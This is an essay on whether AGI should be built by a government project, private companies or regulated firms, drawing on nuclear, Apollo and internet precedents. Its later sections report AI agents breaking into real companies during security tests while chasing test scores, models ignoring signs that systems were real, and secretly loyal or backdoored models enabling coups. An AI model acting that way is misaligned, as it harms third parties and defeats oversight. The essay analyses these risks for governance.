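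The comparison understates what a focused programme could do. Companies use many of their data centres to serve customers, so $100 billion spent entirely on research would be much more than 14 percent of the world's spending on AI research. Private money may also become scarcer. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. If investors lose patience, governments could again become important funders.

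The historian Adam Tooze considers private finance the main reason that AI is not a new Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A sudden halt to AI investment might well cause one. Tooze also warns that people choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, and talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima.

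### The argument over which analogy to use

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission chose the Manhattan Project as its model in 2024 because it wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. The choice is reasonable if AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting military advantage, because the wartime project is the clearest example of a government turning recent science into a decisive weapon within a few years. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

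The commission's plan resembled the original less than its name suggests. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and to give the industry priority for scarce supplies. It did not call for a secret laboratory or a single commander.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. They point out that the bomb had a single use, while AI is valuable in almost every field, so a country gains most by applying it widely. A secret military programme would make that harder. They also fear that secrecy would destroy public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but the public turned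 against it because they associated it with weapons and invisible radiation.

Chessen and Martell also worry that talk of a Manhattan Project could provoke an arms race that the United States might lose. Training large models takes enormous amounts of electricity and construction, and China is very good at providing both. They would present AGI as a peaceful scientific goal instead.

Chessen and Martell are right that the atomic bomb had a narrow purpose, but Apollo is an odd model for spreading a technology through the economy. It also had one narrow goal, and Kantor and Whalley found little sign that it made American manufacturers more productive. Chessen and Martell borrow Apollo's openness and civilian leadership more than its methods, and much of what they propose has little to do with the Moon landing. For example, they want local offices that help small businesses adopt AI, modelled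 on those that have long advised American farmers.

Gibbons rejects the Manhattan Project framing for a different reason. A nuclear weapon causes mass death when a national leader orders its use, whereas an AI company's chief executive can release a model that harms nobody until other people use it for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The comparison is still useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a similar rule could apply to releasing the most dangerous models.

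Others doubt that any government could now have the control the United States had in 1945. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments have already lost the chance to monopolise AI's development. LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI at home harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that countries should do it first.

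People can draw opposite policy lessons from the same project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lesson of the Manhattan Project is to invest in talent and steady research funding. That is close to the opposite of a crash programme. Because the analogy can support both policies, it isn't a strong argument for either.

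Hatz gives the best defence of using analogies. A comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it helps to work out why an old policy would fail for the new one. For instance, many people have proposed a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Most studies find that inspectors would struggle to track software that changes quickly and is easy to hide, so researchers have looked at controlling chips instead.

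### How control shifts as a technology matures

Most of these comparisons treat AI as fixed at one stage. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) instead describes a life cycle in which the state, firms and researchers gain and lose influence.

When a technology is new, nobody knows whether the research will make money, so the state pays for most of it. Once firms see a profit, they take over the funding, hire many of the researchers, and become better than the state at producing new technology. Eventually a few large firms dominate the market, and the government regulates them more heavily, often after a widely reported accident or misuse. The state therefore loses the influence it had from funding research but gains influence through law. Researchers always depend on someone else's money, and they lose influence as the work shifts from discoveries to products.

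Leung checked this model against the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three, as it predicted, firms funded a growing share of research and the government tried to stop the technology from spreading abroad. Its other predictions were less accurate. The US government kept much more power over aerospace than the model implied, because it remained the industry's essential customer. Leung also expected the public to turn against firms that sold technology to the state, but this happened only in cryptography.

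AI companies have many customers besides the government, so it should have less power over them than over rocket makers. Leung nevertheless predicted that the government would restrict them more, especially through export controls, and press them to serve national defence. The American limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, fit this prediction, as does the Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its safeguards. The lapse of the reporting rule in January 2025 doesn't fit, although Leung predicted a general trend, not a steady increase.

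Three histories from one country are weak evidence for a general law, and Leung was explaining who has power, not whether they use it well. But the life cycle helps with choosing precedents. ARPANET and the early purchases of chips come from a stage that AI has already passed. The disputes over encryption, Section 230 and reactor licensing come from a stage much like the present one, when companies had a working product and the government was deciding what to allow. Those disputes are probably better guides to how government involvement will affect AI than the Manhattan Project is.

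### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from earlier technologies | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and legal protection make harm more likely | Yes | Outsiders can't correct dangers they don't know about |
| An agency with a stake in a technology polices it badly | Probably | The conflict of interest is the same |
| Rivalry makes governments take more risks | Yes | The United States and China are competing |
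| States are better at building known designs than finding new ones | Partly | Nobody knows how much of AGI is still undiscovered |
| Public research pays off well but slowly | Partly | The gains may come too late to affect AGI |
| A government buyer can create an industry | Mostly no | AI companies already have many customers |
| Open release lets others build on a technology | Yes | This applies to harmful uses as well |
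| Approving each design in advance makes it safer | Only if reviews are fast | Models change much faster than reactors |
| One government can end a dangerous programme | Mostly no | Many companies in several countries build AI |
| Inspectors can check an arms agreement | Partly | Chips are easier to track than software |

The conflict of interest may already exist. The NSA reportedly vets unreleased models, but it also breaks foreign codes, and a model that finds weaknesses in encryption would help it do so. The agency might then prefer to keep a weakness secret instead of getting it fixed. Leung describes how the NSA covertly lobbied for weaker encryption standards in the past, which made its own work easier and everyone else's messages less safe.

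Whether a state could speed up AGI depends on what remains to be discovered. Levin and Maas imagine a US government deciding to build an atomic bomb in 1932. Even with 40 percent of GDP, it would probably not have had a working bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet discovered fission, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had broken the problem into separate engineering tasks, such as enriching uranium, that thousands of people could work on at once. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed to build a thinking machine largely because it started too early.

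In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AGI was probably not yet an engineering problem, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. Technology companies could have provided much more if they had thought AGI was close. By the same reasoning, today's larger budgets suggest that AGI has become an engineering problem. But if it has, a state programme would have less to add, because companies are already working on AGI with more money than the Manhattan Project had.

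Secrecy also protects AI less well than it protected the bomb. Soviet spies stole American designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plutonium plant. A trained AI model is a file, and a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy a two-terabyte model in under five hours. The thief would then need chips to run the model but not to train it. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from the Soviet spying that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time to do it.

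The ease of copying also changes the lesson of the internet. ARPA's decision to publish the internet's protocols worked well because people mostly used them to build useful things, and governments could still act against particular harmful services. A company that publishes a model gives every user the same freedom, but it can't recall the model if someone finds a way to make a weapon with it. Openness is still a good general policy for AI research and safety tests, but it is much riskier for the most capable models.

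Nuclear regulation needs the most adapting for AI. The NRC now aims to review a reactor in 18 months or less. An AI developer that produced a new model every four months would have four newer ones by the end of such a review. Several works in Hatz's review therefore recommend checking developers throughout training, testing and use. Others keep a central principle of nuclear safety, that the developer must show the risk is below an agreed limit before going ahead. A regulator could apply that principle to a company's methods and security without approving every model separately.

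President Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with one decision because the government ran all of it. A president who wanted to stop frontier AI would have to halt work at several companies, probably fight them in court and accept large losses for their investors. Developers in other countries could still continue.

Stopping everyone from training frontier models would take an international agreement, and nuclear controls offer a partial precedent. Inspectors can't search the world's computers for a forbidden program, but training these models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could count and track the chips somewhat as they track uranium. However, chips are harder to detect because they don't give off radiation, and anyone with a stolen or published model can skip the expensive training that chip controls are meant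 to prevent.

Countries would also have to gain from signing an agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have preserved the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful, and one explanation in Hatz's review is that by then each superpower could destroy the other, so both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders don't yet agree on what they would both lose in an AI race, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has shown them.

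## Would a government-run AI project be safer than competing companies?

The philosopher Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. Nobody can therefore compare a state developer with a private one, so any answer has to rely on older programmes, the companies' behaviour so far and a good deal of guesswork.

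Some AI executives take the idea seriously. Early in 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In June Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, was warning other executives that supporters of nationalising the labs had the momentum.

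### Two arguments for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, the companies could collapse even though millions of people find their products useful. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over at that point. National laboratories would develop the models, local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water, and staff would earn civil service pay.

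A public owner would have no investors to repay, so it could drop the goal of AGI and concentrate on useful tools. It could also avoid paying for several nearly identical training runs. This is a good argument if the government shares those modest aims, but the current US government doesn't. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". The financial condition hasn't been met either. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put the company's quarterly revenue at $17 billion and its operating loss at $567 million.

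The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. If the people building a technology think it could do that, it is hard to explain why a few unelected owners should decide how to build it. After some readers took the column for a bailout plan, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

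Schneier and Sanders's case is stronger if the companies fail, and Ackerman's if they succeed. Ackerman's plan would face the harder legal fight. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, two years after Congress passed the Defense Production Act. Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but nationalisation would put the companies directly under that state's control.

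### The case for leaving the companies private

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both outright nationalisation and partial forms in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that markets find out by letting many firms try different things and customers choose. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are worthwhile. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies, and a government with a stake that large would have a financial reason to protect them from new competitors.

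Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York, has attacked President Trump's AI ownership plan on political grounds, saying it would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*).

The history of government AI programmes supports Thierer on innovation. Japan, Britain and the United States all backed AI based on hand-written rules in the 1980s, while research on neural networks continued on small grants from other funders. Thierer's argument is weaker on safety, because competing companies find out what customers will pay for, and customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers. Thierer would deal with such harms through general regulation and broad taxes, which leaves open how strict the regulation should be.

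### Selling shares to the world, or sharing with allies

Bostrom proposes a middle course called open global investment. One or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In one version, a single country could own up to 20 percent of the leading company. The US government could still block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. The company might place data centres in several countries, so a government that broke its promise could seize only some of them.

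Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, which is slightly more equal.

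The comparison overstates the benefits of the share model, because investors have to buy their stakes. If the market already expects AGI to be very profitable, the share price will include most of that gain, which earlier owners will keep. The plan's promises are also easy to break. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over two exceptions in a contract, and a government under more pressure might well break a promise not to nationalise. The US government also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it is unlikely to let China buy a fifth of the leading AI company.

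Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies have a lot to offer, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Canada and France have plentiful electricity. The table shows how Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one, with 1 as the best.

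| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tested properly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgement, and they don't show how large the gaps are. They put the national project ahead of the private one on legitimacy, security and testing, and behind it on the other four. By these ranks, someone who worries most about theft should prefer a national project, while someone who worries most about war or abuse of power should prefer the companies.

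The allied project does best on most properties because several governments would have to go along with its decisions. For example, a leader could not easily plan a surprise attack with it, since the allies would probably find out. But Belfield expects the United States to consult the others and make the final decisions itself, which would weaken this protection. The allies' main power would be to leave, and that might matter little once the United States had AGI.

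A project run jointly by several governments would be even harder to set up. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores the idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) but doesn't currently plan to take most of that work further.

### Would one project end the race?

A company that spends six months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the government merged the companies, this pressure would disappear at home. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that the gain in safety is smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, as the Soviet rocket bureaus did, and regulation can slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies have a reason to expose faults in each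 other's products.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose that American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese ones in 42. Merging the American companies into one project might cut their time to 30 months and double the lead to a year. The project could then spend six months on extra safety work and still finish six months ahead. But if the Chinese government responded by merging its own developers and also saved six months, the American lead would shrink back to six months, and both countries would have six months less to prepare.

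A larger lead helps only if leaders are willing to use the extra time for safety. A president who has told voters that the project exists to beat China will find it politically difficult to stop near the end. Trump said the government's new AI task force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

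Merging might not speed up American work much, either. Suppose five companies have equal computing power and each doubles its own every six months. A merged project would start with five times as much as any one of them, which each would have reached alone in about 14 months. If progress depends only on computing power, the merger saves 14 months. If officials need ten months to combine the staff and systems, and nothing else gets done during that time, the saving falls to four months. If bureaucracy then slows the project by a quarter, it loses those four months over the next 16.

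If bureaucracy slowed the project, that would disappoint people who mainly want to beat China, but people who think AI is advancing too fast might consider the delay one of the project's main benefits, as long as China didn't catch up.

### Is a bigger target easier to defend?

The RAND Corporation defined five levels of security for AI developers. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two are meant to withstand attacks by governments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable states without government help.

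A single project would have that help, a larger security budget and fewer separate systems to defend. It would also be a more tempting target. Forethought's analysis suggests that the Chinese government might take the project as proof that AGI was decisive and try harder and sooner to steal it. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings for spies to target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would probably do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China.

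Governments lose secrets as well. In 2017 unknown hackers published attack tools that the NSA had developed. Weeks later, other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Governments can also help with security without owning the project. The Pentagon already sets security rules for the private companies that make its weapons.

### How AI could make a coup easier

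A company that built AGI first would be very powerful, but a government already has an army, a police force and the power to make laws. Rulers have been limited by their need for other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

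*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what would happen if rulers no longer needed soldiers, police and officials because AI systems could do their work, as they eventually could. If designers made those systems obey one leader, that leader could order them to do things people would refuse to do. A developer could also hide a loyalty in a model, so that it behaved normally until the person it secretly served needed it. Even without either of these, a small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military computers and produce propaganda.

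Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model hold those posts, they will probably all make the same decision. If they do, and the chance of refusal is still 10 percent, the chance that all 20 obey is 90 percent.

The same arithmetic could protect a democracy. If developers trained the model to refuse illegal orders very reliably, every copy would refuse, whereas no one can count on 20 frightened officers all doing so. So it matters a great deal who writes the model's rules and who can check them. In February Anthropic could refuse to remove its safeguards because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and customers. The head of a state laboratory who refused might be fired.

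Private control is also dangerous, because a company that supplies the armed forces with AI could secretly make it loyal to the company's chief executive. In a hurried race, executives also have an excuse to skip the checks that might detect this. But when several companies develop AI, experts outside each one understand the technology and have a reason to expose a rival. A government can also buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model doesn't control all its military systems.

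How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that whoever builds AGI first can decide the world's future. The winner could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

### A tentative verdict against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because the risk from concentrated power outweighs the uncertain gains in safety and security. They stress how unsure they are, and argue that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

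Their conclusion depends on how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. If it is 8 percent, for example, and centralising would cut it by a quarter but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent, then centralising would remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 3. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 40 percent, cutting it by a quarter would remove 10 points, so they should favour centralising if the two outcomes are equally bad.

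The main reply in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both safe and disastrous balls. More projects draw more balls, and one disastrous ball may be enough, so five careful developers can together be riskier than one careless one. The commenter thinks that attackers have a built-in advantage over defenders, because people are easy to kill and threaten. If so, a safe AGI that arrived three months before a dangerous one would give little protection.

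Davidson answered that a single responsible company might make the others safer, either by discovering how to make AI safe and sharing the method, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that would convince them to change course. Davidson would prefer five projects, two of which had solved the safety problem, to one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

The two sides disagree about whether safe projects can contain or convert dangerous ones. In this comparison, a single project has a 40 percent chance of success, while five projects are certain to include two safe ones and three dangerous ones. Five projects are better if the two safe ones have more than a 40 percent chance of containing or converting the other three. Davidson thinks the safe projects have the advantage with present systems, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

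The commenter also doubted that companies would share valuable safety methods with competitors, and had not seen them compete to be safest. Another objection was that regulation strict enough to decide who trains which models amounts to centralisation. Davidson replied that it doesn't, because a regulator that can refuse permission doesn't control the technology. The distinction matters because a corrupt regulator could block a good model or approve a bad one, but would not have an AI workforce of its own.

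### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government project less dangerous if one goes ahead, without taking a side on whether to centralise. Under the proposal, technical staff would report to the project's leaders every few months, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and each time the effective computing power used in training grew by a set amount. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president, through a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

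Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling a duty officer, who would carry out the order without asking anyone else. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it persuaded them not to shut it down. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line.

Frivolous or malicious halts to training are a reasonable worry, but they might not waste much time. If the project had 1,000 technical staff and each stopped training needlessly once in five years, there would be 200 halts a year. At an hour each, they would take up 2.3 percent of the year.

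Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a three-person panel, where a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process. Such a panel might have helped the engineers who warned about Challenger's seals, because it would ideally sit outside their chain of command.

The most powerful safeguard would be a civilian board of technical experts that votes before training begins, before fine-tuning, before staff use the model internally and each time the model receives new permissions. To go ahead, the team would need a supermajority and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit. Reactor designers, for example, must show that a large core meltdown should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more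 advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts.

The plan would also separate the people who measure risks from those who manage them, limit how much research AI systems may do on their own, prepare for diplomatic crises and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

A government project would have one advantage here because it could set a single threshold for stopping, whereas if one company stops, a rival may carry on. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its safety policy, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

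The difficulty is making the government obey its own board. Congress could give the board legal authority, but it also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission independence, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no convincing plan to stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it has enormous power.

### What the companies' own record shows

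In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI models got into real organisations' computers during security tests. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

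Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

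The companies responded partly by letting in more outsiders. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

Such access has already been useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all training runs of its most capable models. But the companies choose their assessors and can redact the assessors' reports. When METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

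Governments have done less so far. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

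A government operator would have prevented some of these failures if it had run the tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, as military agencies often do for secret work. But companies could do the same, and a regulator could require it.

A state project would probably have repeated the deeper failure. Models that chase a high score, or ignore evidence that they are doing damage, learn to do so in training, and the project would have hired many of the same engineers and used the same methods, at least at first. The engineers might have had more time to fix the problem, but only if the race with China allowed it.

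A government could have hidden the failures much more easily. Its officials could have classified the incidents, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak, although victims outside the government might still have noticed the break-ins. California would also have found it much harder to sue a federal project, because US law protects the government from many claims over its policy decisions. Public power plants and waterworks have also complied slightly less well with environmental and health rules than private ones. The companies' record is therefore a good reason to distrust them, but a weaker reason to expect a government owner to do better.

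### Regulation without ownership

In *Who should own AI?*, the Singapore columnist Khanna (2026) wants the state to act as a referee instead of the main player, and to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test new tools. Khanna was responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry.

Belfield describes how a referee might work. Companies would first have to tell the government about large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before starting, as they already must for a rocket launch. They would also have to meet stricter security standards. Auditors could check for secret training by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with something else would respond late. A regulator could block the release of a model that failed independent tests. A company that broke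 the rules could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would also work under this arrangement, as the table suggests.

| Safeguard | Could it work without public ownership? |
|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the law requires them |
| Power for staff to stop training | Yes, with legal protection for those who use it |
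| Expert board that approves each stage | Yes, as a licensing agency |
| Separate audit and risk teams | Yes |
| Planning for international crises | Yes, the government can do this itself |
| Technology to verify agreements | Yes, with public funding |
| Limits on automated AI research | Partly, because inspectors may struggle to see it |

A binding rule would also remove much of the pressure on American developers to cut corners, because they would all have to stop at the same threshold. Several companies could still expose one another's mistakes, and courts could still hear claims against them. The sale of American nuclear reactors to competing companies is an encouraging precedent. The federal regulator stayed the same, output rose, and researchers found no sign that safety got worse.

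Regulation has weaknesses that government ownership might avoid. Inspectors see what a company shows them, while an owner can in principle see everything. Companies can hire away a regulator's best staff or persuade Congress to weaken the rules. Regulation also can't combine the companies' computing power, so it would not produce a larger lead over China.

Ackerman criticises a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress because it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because other laws could still punish smaller harms. The more practical problem is that regulators would have to show in advance that a disaster was likely, whereas a safety case would require the company to show that it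 was unlikely. When nobody fully understands a new model, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose.
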